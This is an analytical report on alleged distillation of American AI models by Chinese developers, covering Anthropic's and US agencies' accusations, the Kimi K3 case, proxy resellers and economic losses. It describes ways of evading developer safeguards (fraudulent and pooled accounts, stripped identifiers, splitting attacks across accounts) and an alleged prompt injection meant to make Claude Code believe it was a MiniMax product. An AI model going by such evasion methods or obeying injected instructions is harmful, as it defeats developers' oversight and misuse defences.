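A student model is trained only on the original's answers to the questions the copier asked. Anything else it learns has to generalize from those answers, and facts generalize poorly. Gudibande and colleagues measured this with Natural Questions, a test of the kind of facts found in Wikipedia. Their 13-billion-parameter base model scored 20 and ChatGPT scored 31. Training the base model on general ChatGPT conversations lowered its score to 15. Training it instead on about 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions and answers in the style of the test raised its score to 27, closing nearly two-thirds of the gap between the base model and ChatGPT.

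Habits of reasoning seem to spread further, into subjects the student wasn't trained on. In one experiment by Guha and colleagues, a student trained only on programming questions, with traces and answers from R1, averaged 40.7 on two science tests, compared with about 29 for the base model it started from. Part of the gain may have come from learning to work through a question to the end, since the base model did no better than guessing on GPQA, one of the two tests. The final student, trained on all 1.2 million examples, still scored 10.2 on the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard specialist questions, compared with 12.7 for the base model.

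A copier also can't collect answers that the teacher refuses to give, such as how to make a weapon. The student may learn to refuse such requests as well, as the models that Gudibande and colleagues trained did to some extent. A copier who asks Fable 5 about hacking or biology gets only answers from Opus 4.8, a weaker model. If a developer keeps a model in-house, copiers get no outputs from it to train on.

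A student model with these gaps may still have dangerous knowledge from pretraining. The general coding and reasoning skills it learns from a teacher's harmless answers could make that knowledge more useful.

### How much do commercial rivals owe to distillation?

Most of these experiments used small student models and public data, so they provide little evidence of how much distillation has helped the large Chinese models that compete with American ones. In the Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, an unnamed US official says Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagree and call it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design, but neither they nor the official give a measurement.

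It isn't clear that the gap has narrowed steadily. A separate comparison by Epoch AI found that since 2023 Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Kimi K3 did come very close in July 2026, and Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) argues that distillation alone can hardly explain a gap that small. But the best models distilled from R1 also came close to it, so that argument isn't decisive. Timing may be better evidence, because Anthropic released Fable 5 only in June, probably too late to help train K3, as Lambert points out. Older American models were available in time, however, so this doesn't settle the allegation that Moonshot trained K3 on American models' outputs.

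Lambert mainly argues that distillation now makes up a smaller part of training. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes how DeepSeek's R1 made large-scale reinforcement learning the central stage of post-training in 2025. At that stage, a model learns mainly from its own attempts, and generating them takes most of the computing power. A rival's text can help the model get started but can't replace those attempts. Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, agrees and thinks the main difficulty is building varied tasks whose scoring the model can't cheat. Millidge also notes that DeepSeek trained one version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, without first training it on reasoning traces. This worked, but less efficiently and with some odd behaviour.

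DeepSeek's experiment shows that a developer can do without copied traces, but it doesn't show how much time or money the traces save. Even a small amount of copied data could save months if it let reinforcement learning start on tasks the student would otherwise always fail. It is also getting harder to run a test free of copied traces. Microsoft has said that one of its recent models developed reasoning without them, but Millidge doubts that the company could have removed every trace from its training data, because so many are now on the internet.

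Both researchers have a stake in the question. Zyphra distils from other models, and Lambert builds open models and opposes new restrictions on distillation. The American companies and officials who stress the importance of distillation also have a stake.

Some of the confusion comes from the word "distillation", which covers different practices. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that developers of frontier models use distillation widely, which seems to contradict Lambert, but much of this involves a company's own models. A developer might train several specialist models, then combine them by having a student model write its own attempts and learn from the probabilities the specialists assign to each token. A copier can't do this with a closed rival that returns only text, but could with an open-weight model.

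Epoch AI tentatively guesses that training on the leading companies' outputs lets other developers reach similar abilities with several times less computing power. It compares the leading American companies with developers that have about a tenth as much computing power, including many Chinese ones. If the saving were fourfold, that tenfold disadvantage would shrink to two and a half. Inventing better methods or reproducing the leaders' methods probably wouldn't help these developers enough, because the leaders can do both as well, whereas training on the leaders' outputs mostly helps those who are behind.

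Epoch AI acknowledges that the evidence for that guess is thin. Olmo 3 beat comparable open models with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. OpenAI's smaller "mini" models are another example. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but OpenAI had full access to its own teacher model, which an outside copier would not have.

Copiers allegedly collected enough data to matter. Interconnects estimates that the exchanges Anthropic attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with about 20 billion in Olmo 3's whole supervised fine-tuning set. Lambert accepts that this much data could meaningfully improve a model but doubts that it was crucial. In the podcast, Lambert suggests that copying might gain a developer a few months in a particular subject, but this is a judgement, and Lambert's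 essay on the uplift from distillation gives no figure for it.

Some Chinese models say they are Claude when asked. Lambert regards this as a side effect of fine-tuning on Claude's text. It is evidence that the training data included such text, but it doesn't show how much ability the models gained from it.

To measure the effect, a developer would have to train the same base model twice with the same reinforcement learning, starting once from a closed rival's traces and once from an open-weight model's. Florian Brand, who appeared on the Interconnects podcast with Lambert, doubts that anyone will publish such a test, because it would expose how the developer got the traces. *America First*, from the newsletter mtslive, suggests tracking what share of each foreign model's abilities derives from American models, but nobody has a way to calculate that share. In *"How many months are Chinese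 models behind" is the wrong question*, on the forum LessWrong, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) call distillation's influence "plausibly significant", and the public evidence doesn't support a much more precise claim.

The effect of cutting off access depends on what a copier could use instead. Millidge points out that Western developers pay experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning, and that Chinese companies could hire experts at home to do the same. This would be slower and much more expensive than querying a model. Chinese companies could also learn from each other's open-weight models. If Millidge is right, a developer that lost access to American models would have higher costs and make slower progress in subjects where those models are far ahead, but it could still compete.

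## Who is known or accused to have built competing services this way?

US companies and government agencies have accused six Chinese developers of training commercial models on American models' outputs without permission: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The accusers have published counts, dates and lists of models but few of the underlying records, so outsiders can check only part of the case. One of the few admissions concerns an American company, xAI. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) cites Elon Musk's court testimony that xAI, his AI company, "partly" distilled OpenAI's models.

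### Anthropic's account of three campaigns

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek is the best known of the three, but its alleged share was under 1%. Still, 150,000 exchanges is far more than the 1,000 examples that can noticeably improve a capable model, though well below the 800,000 that DeepSeek took from its own R1 model to train smaller ones. These counts cover only the Claude traffic that Anthropic detected.

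MiniMax allegedly wanted Claude's skill at coding and using software tools. Moonshot allegedly wanted those too, along with data analysis, image understanding and the ability to operate a computer. Anthropic says Moonshot later also tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces.

DeepSeek's alleged requests were more varied. Some asked Claude to grade answers for use in reinforcement learning. Others gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to write out reasoning that might have led to it. This reconstructed reasoning may differ from the reasoning Anthropic hides, but another model can still be trained on it. Still others asked for harmless substitutes for politically sensitive questions, such as questions about dissidents. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted to train its models to steer conversations away from censored topics.

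Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in each attribution. It compared IP addresses, request metadata and the infrastructure that sent the requests. Other companies had also seen some of the same actors on their platforms. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans.

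If Anthropic read these records correctly, they are good evidence of who sent the requests. They are weaker evidence of how the senders used the answers, because Anthropic cannot see a rival's training runs. Staff at an AI company might also use Claude to write code or to compare it with their own model, so Anthropic's case for distillation depends on the repetitive pattern of the requests.

The evidence about MiniMax is a little stronger, because Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours. That fits a company collecting training data from the best available model. But a reseller's ordinary customers would also switch quickly to a better model, and Anthropic says resellers mixed customer traffic with extraction traffic.

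### Accusations by other companies, and against them

Eleven days before Anthropic's post, Reuters reported on a memo in which OpenAI said DeepSeek had trained its AI by distilling US models. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) cites that report, along with an NBC News story in which Google said attackers had used more than 100,000 prompts to try to clone its Gemini chatbot. Google Cloud reported extraction attempts by "researchers and private sector companies globally".

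Uren (2026) reported in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* that Anthropic also accused Alibaba in late June of the "largest known distillation attack" on its models. Anthropic had already attributed 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, so the figure for Alibaba should be higher if Anthropic measured both campaigns by exchanges. According to Desai and colleagues, Anthropic has also named Zhipu, now known as Z.ai.

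Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported on an April White House memo in which Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, promised to share intelligence about the campaigns with American developers. Kratsios also argued that abilities acquired this way might not last, because developers would get better at blocking such campaigns.

### The joint advisory of September 2026

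On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory naming all six companies. Its title, as given by the NSA, refers to "Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies". The agencies allege that the six companies have extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The agencies also call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement".

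The agencies were unusually specific about which company had used which models. The table combines details from SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* and CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*.

| Company | US models it allegedly used | Alleged period | Alleged purpose |
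|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Four Claude models, two Gemini models, several GPT-4 variants, GPT-5, Grok 4 | Since late 2024 | Training R1 and V3, including for legal work and agents |
| Moonshot | 18 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-4o | Since mid-2025 | Training Kimi K2 and K3, including for maths and software engineering |
| Alibaba | Claude, GPT-5 | Late 2025 | Improving Qwen at customer service and agent tasks |
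| MiniMax | Claude Sonnet and Opus, the coding tool Claude Code, Gemini | Not given in these accounts | Training M2, including its reasoning |
| StepFun | Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, several GPT-5 variants | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Improving Step 4 at coding and agent tasks |
| Z.ai | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | By mid-2026 | Developing step-by-step reasoning |

SecureWorld also describes the companies' alleged methods. StepFun spread its requests over a pool of employees' accounts. Some companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and automatically stripped identifying details from their traffic. MiniMax allegedly tried to convince Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product by inserting instructions into the text it was processing.

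The agencies say DeepSeek's claim that training V3 cost \$5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out data obtained through distillation. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later, before any of the Claude, Gemini and Grok models on the list existed, so only the GPT-4 variants could have helped to train the original versions. The newer models could have contributed to the updates that DeepSeek later released under the same names, but the \$5.6 million figure was never meant to cover those.

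The advisory also draws partly on the companies' own accusations. The agencies repeat Anthropic's observation that MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours, and they cite industry reports about networks of fraudulent accounts. They may also have secret intelligence, but the public text doesn't show how much of the advisory confirms Anthropic's findings and how much repeats them.

The agencies wrote, as quoted in Gizmodo's *U.S. Agencies Issue Stern Rebuke of China-Based AI Companies Over Alleged Distillation*, that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". The phrase means that the government probably knew about the practice, not that it ordered it. SecureWorld notes that the agencies presented no direct evidence of state direction. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's request for comment, while a Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations.

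### Did Moonshot distil Fable to make Kimi K3?

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that it performs within three points of Claude Fable 5 and costs much less per task. On 22 July, Kratsios wrote on X that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. According to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026), he also alleged that Moonshot had built an internal platform for switching quickly between methods of accessing US models. Moonshot had not commented when SiliconANGLE published its report the next day. China's commerce ministry later rejected the allegation, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

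CyberScoop reported that Kratsios did not explain how the government had learned this. The September advisory repeated the claim and added the list of 18 models. In the same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentioned one case of illicit distillation involving a Fable or Mythos-class model. That case is consistent with the allegation against Moonshot but doesn't establish it.

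Braden Hancock, a researcher at the Laude Institute and co-founder of Snorkel AI, told TechCrunch that there was no time to copy Fable, because it had been public only since 1 July, about two weeks before K3 appeared. But Anthropic had first launched the model on 9 June and suspended it on 12 June, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A copier could therefore have used Fable for about 18 of the 37 days between its first launch and K3's.

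Eighteen days is far too short to train a model like K3 from the beginning, but it may be long enough for a last round of fine-tuning. K3 uses about 104 billion of its parameters for each token, according to Diogenes / Oratis, in *Kimi K3*. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. Suppose Moonshot had collected 4 billion tokens, about as many as DeepSeek used to train its small models on R1's answers. The training would then take

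$$6 \times (1.04 \times 10^{11}) \times (4 \times 10^{9}) \approx 2.5 \times 10^{21} \text{ operations}.$$

If an accelerator performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, a thousand of them could finish in under two hours. Collecting the data would take longer. At 5,000 tokens per answer, 4 billion tokens is 800,000 answers, or about 53,000 a day for 15 days. Hundreds of accounts could collect that many with each sending at most a few hundred requests a day.

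Developers sometimes leave fine-tuning until the end. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open-source models, was fine-tuned after reinforcement learning. Nobody outside Moonshot knows whether K3 had a similar last step, and a careful company would also need time to test the result.

The short interval is therefore a strong argument against Fable being the main source of K3's abilities, but a weak one against Kratsios's allegation, which was only that Moonshot used Fable in K3's development. Nathan Lambert's objection, which SiliconANGLE also quotes, also concerns how much distillation can achieve. He argues that if fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers were enough, everyone could easily catch up with K3 by training on K3's outputs, and they haven't. Even if he is right, Moonshot could have distilled Fable and gained little from it.

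**Writing style.** The best independent evidence comes from Desai and colleagues, who generated stories, news articles and opinion pieces with 34 models from 11 developers. They showed each text to other models and asked which developer's model had written it. Three of these judges, Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, were right at least 97% of the time about texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but they attributed 89% or more of the texts from Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude. Fable 5.2 had correctly attributed 93% of the texts from Kimi K2.5 and 77% of those from K2.6, K3's two predecessors, to Moonshot.

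One possible innocent explanation is that Fable 5.2 guessed Claude because its training data end in June 2026, before K3 came out, and so contain no examples of K3's style. Opus 5.5 and Argon also attributed most texts by the much older Kimi K2 to Claude. Desai and colleagues therefore examined the judges' reasons. All three judges cited the same dry wit in K3's texts as in Claude's, and they cited this and other Claude traits far less often for earlier Kimi models. A statistical analysis of style that did not rely on the judges found the same change.

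This makes it likely that text written by Claude influenced K3. The test doesn't show which Claude model wrote that text or how Moonshot obtained it. Moonshot could have collected it through fraudulent accounts, or from public datasets and web pages. The imitation experiments of 2023 showed that style is the easiest thing to copy, so a close resemblance in prose doesn't mean that K3's reasoning came from Claude. Desai and colleagues also found that the prose of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 resembles Claude's, while that of xAI's Grok 4.7 and models from Alibaba and MiniMax resembles that of OpenAI's GPT.

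In a joint UK and US government test, Kimi K3 was far behind the leading American models at turning software flaws into working attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain this. Because Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, a model trained on Claude's answers could come close to Claude in ordinary coding but remain weak at attacks.

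The explanation is plausible, but the same weakness would be unsurprising in a model that had never learned from Claude. The Decoder notes that Chinese models have consistently trailed American ones in this field. Suppose a model distilled from Claude would show the weakness 95% of the time, and a Chinese model trained without Claude 80% of the time. Someone who began by thinking the two explanations equally likely should then raise the probability of distillation from 50% to only

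$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.80} \approx 54\%.$$

These percentages are invented, but the result stays modest unless the weakness would be rare without distillation. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that K3 also lags in maths. Anthropic's safety classifiers have no reason to block maths, so something other than a filtered teacher must explain that gap, and it might explain the weak hacking skills too.

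The public evidence makes it probable that Moonshot trained K3 on some text from Claude. The claim about Fable depends mostly on information that the US government and Anthropic have not released. Even if that claim is true, Fable was probably a late addition to a model whose main abilities came from elsewhere.

### What Chinese researchers publish openly

People who distil American models have often described it in print. The Reuters review, carried by AsiaOne, covered more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government records. In an April 2025 paper, for example, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the answers, then trained smaller Qwen models on them. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery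 company Meituan described having GPT-4o write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems, then using the plans to help train a smaller model to organise such teams.

Reuters found that the practice had moved beyond universities. Companies had developed software to automate it, and specialist workers prepared the training material. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that it appeals to teams with little computing power because they can pay for one expensive answer from an American model and reuse it repeatedly. Government documents encouraged distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for industry but contained no instruction to use American models.

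These documents are better evidence than the accusations in one respect, because the researchers themselves name the teacher model and describe the method. But the examples Reuters describes are mostly small projects aimed at particular skills. They show that Chinese developers regard training on the outputs of American models as normal, which makes the larger allegations easier to believe but doesn't confirm that any company ran thousands of fraudulent accounts.

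Publishing a method also doesn't show whether it was authorised. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and may apply differently to a university experiment than to a commercial product. Alibaba, Meituan and the university did not respond to Reuters.

### Resellers as services in their own right

Proxy resellers pass their customers' requests on to Claude or GPT without authorisation, so they don't need to train a model. According to SecureWorld, the US agencies call these businesses "transfer stations" and describe a grey market that sells access at a fraction of the official price. The market serves people in China whom American developers don't accept as customers and whose government also restricts access to foreign models.

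Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their cloud services with Anthropic's permission. A proxy reseller has no such agreement, and its business depends on the developer not recognising its accounts.

A reseller can undercut the company whose model it sells because developers charge different customers different prices. Suppose a \$200 monthly subscription allows a heavy user to consume tokens that would cost \$1,000 through the API. A reseller who resells all of those tokens at 40% of the API price takes in \$400, twice what it paid. The agencies describe companies running premium subscriptions through pooled accounts. Anthropic says fraudsters most often exploited accounts for education, security research and startups, and such programmes often include discounts or free credit.

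Every customer request and answer passes through the reseller's computers, where the reseller could read it, store it or sell it as training data. Customers also can't easily check that the answers come from the model they paid for.

Resale leaves the model's refusals and classifiers working, but measures aimed at individual users work badly when hundreds of strangers share an account and each person's requests may be spread over many accounts. If someone assembles an attack from harmless-looking requests, the developer may see only scattered parts of it.

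### Building a rival on published weights

A company can build a competing model without training one from scratch by starting from an open-weight model. Cursor, which makes a popular AI coding tool, released a coding model called Composer 2 in March 2026 that it had built by further training Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's open-weight model. Cursor did not mention K2.5 at launch. When users discovered the connection, some thought Cursor had broken Moonshot's licence, which requires very large commercial products to display the model's name. Moonshot then said that Cursor had used K2.5 through an authorised commercial partnership.

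Cursor got a strong base model that it could modify and run, as someone who stole closed weights could, but Cursor could also sell the result openly under its own name.

Developers can also distil open-weight models openly. The *K2-Horizon* team disclosed in its paper that it used Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash as teacher models to write tasks and produce worked examples of agents carrying them out. The team didn't need disguised accounts because anyone can download K3 and run it on rented servers.

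This kind of reuse can pass on the results of earlier copying. If Moonshot did train K3 on Claude's outputs, some of what K3 learned may also be in K2-Horizon, whose developers never sent Claude a request.

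## How much money do the original developers lose?

No developer seems to have published an estimate of its losses from unauthorised copying. The answers copied in even the largest campaign that Anthropic described in February 2026 were probably worth less than \$20 million. Competition from the resulting product could cost the developer far more, but the amount depends on how good the copier's model would have been without copying.

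A developer can lose sales to a cheaper rival, and may have to cut its own prices to keep its remaining customers. It also pays for defences, and it may answer requests that nobody pays for, such as those a copier makes with free credit or a stolen card.

Adding unrecovered research spending to lost sales, as people sometimes do, mostly counts the same loss twice. Suppose a developer spends \$1 billion on a model that would have earned \$1.5 billion after running costs. If copying reduces those earnings to \$800 million, the developer has lost \$700 million, which already includes the \$200 million of unrecovered research spending.

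### What the copied answers are worth

Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to the Chinese developer MiniMax. If Claude's answers averaged 5,000 tokens and cost \$25 per million tokens, the total would be

$$13{,}000{,}000 \times 5{,}000 \times \frac{\$25}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx \$1.6 \text{ million}.$$

The length and the price are both assumptions. The price is roughly that of Claude Opus 4.8. Kimi K3 costs \$15 per million output tokens, according to Gordon (2026), in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock*, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* reports that this is 40% less than Opus 4.8, which implies \$25 if both figures refer to output. The total changes a great deal with other assumptions:

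| Average answer | At \$10 per million tokens | At \$25 | At \$50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | \$0.13 million | \$0.33 million | \$0.65 million |
| 5,000 tokens | \$0.65 million | \$1.6 million | \$3.3 million |
| 25,000 tokens | \$3.3 million | \$8.1 million | \$16.3 million |

These totals leave out the cost of the text that the copier sends to the model. That text costs little when the questions are short, but an agent working on a large program may read far more than it writes.

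Even the highest total is small beside what a frontier developer spends. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows \$8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports Anthropic's expense for the first half of 2026, which averages about \$49 million a day. The \$1.6 million would cover less than an hour of that, and the \$16.3 million about eight hours. The expense presumably includes the computing used to serve customers, so research and training account for only part of it. The \$1.6 million is also 0.3% of \$500 million, a plausible cost for developing one leading system. OpenAI's total costs were \$34 billion in 2025, against revenue of \$13.07 billion, according to leaked accounts described in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

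The comparison shows why copying is attractive, but it overstates the saving because a copier still needs a capable base model, computing power and staff who can train a better model on the answers.

Anthropic's loss depends on how much MiniMax paid and how much the computing cost, so the \$1.6 million doesn't measure it. If MiniMax paid full price, the whole amount was revenue for Anthropic. But the NSA, CISA and FBI say in their September advisory that Chinese companies save money by sharing premium subscriptions. If subscriptions cut the price to a fifth, Anthropic would have received about \$325,000. If the computing behind the answers cost \$10 per million tokens, or \$650,000 in total, Anthropic would then have lost about \$325,000 on the traffic. If nobody had paid, it would have lost \$650,000. Developers don't publish enough about fraud and unpaid use for anyone to replace these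 assumptions with real figures.

### DeepSeek's \$5.6 million

DeepSeek reported a training cost of \$5.6 million for V3, which is the best-known figure for how cheaply a Chinese developer can build a strong model. The US agencies object that this figure leaves out the cost of distilled data, but it leaves out other costs too.

In its technical report, DeepSeek calculated its training cost by multiplying about 2.79 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of \$2 an hour. It stated that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also excludes salaries and the later training that produced R1. Comparing the price of one successful training run with OpenAI's \$34 billion, which paid for a whole company for a year, makes DeepSeek look far more efficient than it was.

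By comparison, the distilled data might have added very little to the cost. Suppose DeepSeek bought 10 billion tokens from OpenAI's GPT-4 models at \$10 per million. It would have paid \$100,000, or less than 2% of the published figure.

The agencies' objection is stronger if the "true cost" of the data means what DeepSeek would have had to spend to produce equally good material without a teacher model. That could include paying experts to write out solutions or repeating some of OpenAI's research. Nobody has shown how to estimate this cost, partly because nobody outside DeepSeek knows how much distilled data V3 was trained on. The \$5.6 million figure is therefore poor evidence of how cheaply a frontier model can be built or how much DeepSeek saved by copying.

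### Turning away paying distillers

Defending against distillation also costs a developer money. Anthropic said it had given up meaningful revenue on trillions of tokens by refusing distillers' traffic, according to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's October 2026 announcement. The announcement, *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026), reported that new methods had cut the amount of data distillers collected by about 90 to 99%.

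At \$25 per million tokens, a trillion tokens would bring in \$25 million. If Anthropic refused five trillion, it gave up \$125 million, or about 0.7% of the \$16.956 billion in third-quarter revenue that Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to \$567m Q3 operating loss on \$5bn of short-term compute*. The real amount is probably lower, because developers charge much less for text sent to a model than for text it generates, and the trillions of tokens may include both.

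Refusing the traffic also saved computing power, which Anthropic was short of. It spent \$5.0 billion in the third quarter on computing rented under short-term commitments, which it said cost significantly more than its long-term contracts. If refusing distillers let Anthropic rent less, the savings offset some of the lost sales.

Honest customers bear part of the cost too. 许 reports that some developers had to update their software to work with the new defences, and that Anthropic now charges for requests blocked by any safeguard that wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of requests. At that limit, a company that sends a million legitimate requests could be billed for up to 1,000 that were blocked.

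Anthropic argues that the industry's incentives favour doing nothing, because distillers are paying customers. A developer that sells to a distiller keeps the whole payment, but the resulting rival model takes customers from every developer. Selling can therefore be profitable for one developer even when it leaves developers as a group worse off. A developer that refuses may lose the sale without preventing the copying, because the distiller can buy from a competitor.

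### Prices, usage and the July sell-off

Kimi K3 put pressure on American prices when it came out in July 2026. It cost \$15 per million output tokens, while Claude Fable 5 cost \$50. *A Chinese Pink Floyd fan is giving Claude and Chat their own* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Bank of America analysts put K3's price at about half that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, even though K3 was the most expensive Chinese model yet. DeepSeek charged \$0.87 for its V4.

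Some customers have moved work to these models. DoorDash's chief technology officer said the food-delivery company was sending "lower-level work" to Kimi. In the week of K3's launch, the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among many companies' models, were all Chinese. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reported in August that Fireworks, which runs open-weight models for customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day. That was twice what OpenAI's API was processing at the end of March.

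But token counts make the lost revenue look larger than it is. A trillion output tokens bring in \$870,000 at V4's price and \$50 million at Fable's. Developers who choose OpenRouter, which makes it easy to switch models, are also probably more sensitive to price than companies that buy directly from Anthropic. The OpenRouter ranking doesn't give the Chinese models' share of all AI use.

On 17 July, the day after K3's launch, shares in the chipmaker TSMC fell 7% and shares in SoftBank fell 9%, which matters here because many investors treat SoftBank as a stand-in for OpenAI. The Nasdaq 100 was down 1% that afternoon. But Gordon notes that a sell-off in chip shares had already begun. The steepest fall he reports was almost 30%, at Z.ai, another Chinese developer with a competing model. This suggests that investors were worried about competition from K3, regardless of how Moonshot had made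 it. The technology analyst Patrick Moorhead called the reaction overdone but thought K3 would make it harder for Anthropic and OpenAI to earn revenue.

None of this isolates the effect of copying, because Chinese models would be cheap without it. Electricity costs less in China than in many parts of the United States, and Chinese developers accept lower profits to win customers. A shortage of advanced chips has pushed them to use computing power efficiently. They also publish their weights, so any hosting company can offer the models without having paid to develop them, which pushes prices towards the cost of running the models. Demand for cheaper models was also growing before K3. In early June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported that some companies were reconsidering their AI spending.

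Anthropic's revenue doesn't show how much it loses to extracted models either. Revenue in the third quarter, when K3 came out, was 47% higher than in the second and 12 times what it had been a year earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers that quarterly growth disappointing and blames unpopular Claude releases, Fable's data-retention rules, strong competition from OpenAI and possibly the season. Anthropic attributed the quarter's \$567 million operating loss mainly to short-term computing and to \$2.0 billion in charges for a donation-matching programme.

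Even a large loss from copying could be hidden in growth that fast. Suppose that a copied model reaches the market $m$ months earlier than it would have without copying, and that during those months it takes a share $s$ of a developer's monthly revenue $R$. The lost sales are then

$$L = R \times s \times m.$$

Anthropic took in about \$5.65 billion a month in the third quarter. If copying saved a rival three months of development, and the rival took 1% of Anthropic's sales for those three months, Anthropic would lose about \$170 million. The loss would be under \$6 million at 0.1% for one month, and about \$1.7 billion at 5% for six months. The public evidence doesn't rule out any of these losses, but the researcher Nathan Lambert's guess that copying might save a developer a few months in a particular subject makes the largest less likely.

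### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. A company must file this document before it sells shares to the US public, and must use it to warn investors about anything that could seriously harm the business. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic says in the filing that outsiders have tried to copy, distil or reverse-engineer its models and may continue to do so. Anthropic warns that this could make its products less distinctive and let competitors launch cheaper ones. It also describes its model weights as valuable targets for state-backed spies.

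The filing also describes an indirect cost. If Anthropic fails to keep foreign states from using its technology, or merely appears to fail, regulators could restrict its business and customers could leave. Export controls already led the company to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers in June.

Because investors can sue a company that misleads them, Anthropic has a reason to be careful about what it tells them, but companies also have a reason to list every harm they can think of, including unlikely ones. In the warnings that Zhou describes, Anthropic says what copying "could" do to its business but doesn't put an amount on any harm so far. The warnings are therefore weak evidence of how much Anthropic has lost, though they are good evidence that it takes the threat seriously.

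### Does copying discourage investment?

The main economic argument against copying is that it could eventually lead to fewer good models. A developer pays for research before it earns anything from the result. If a rival can offer something similar without paying for the same research, which economists call free-riding, competition may push the price down before the developer has recovered its costs. Developers who expect this may invest less in new models.

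How much this matters depends on how long a developer stays ahead. Cloutier and colleagues compared leading closed models with open-weight ones in three periods and found that the time open-weight models needed to catch up roughly halved from each period to the next. An updated version of DeepSeek's R1 took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, while Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5.

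Suppose a model costs \$1 billion to develop and earns \$150 million a month after running costs, but only until a rival catches up. With an 8.5-month lead, it earns \$1,275 million and makes a profit of \$275 million. With a 4.8-month lead, it earns \$720 million and loses \$280 million, so a developer that expected the shorter lead wouldn't build it.

Customers don't all leave when a rival catches up. K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose, but they still preferred Fable for their own daily work. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) argues that large customers have built Claude Code so deeply into their software development and compliance procedures that replacing the model would be hard. Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much at the end of September 2026 as a year earlier, so a mass departure to cheaper models seems unlikely.

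Developers have also kept investing. Rijo reports that Anthropic has committed to about \$895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That is strong evidence against an immediate collapse in investment, but weaker evidence that copying does no harm. Competition can make companies spend more for a while because each has to stay ahead, and Anthropic may be counting on its defences or on governments to limit copying.

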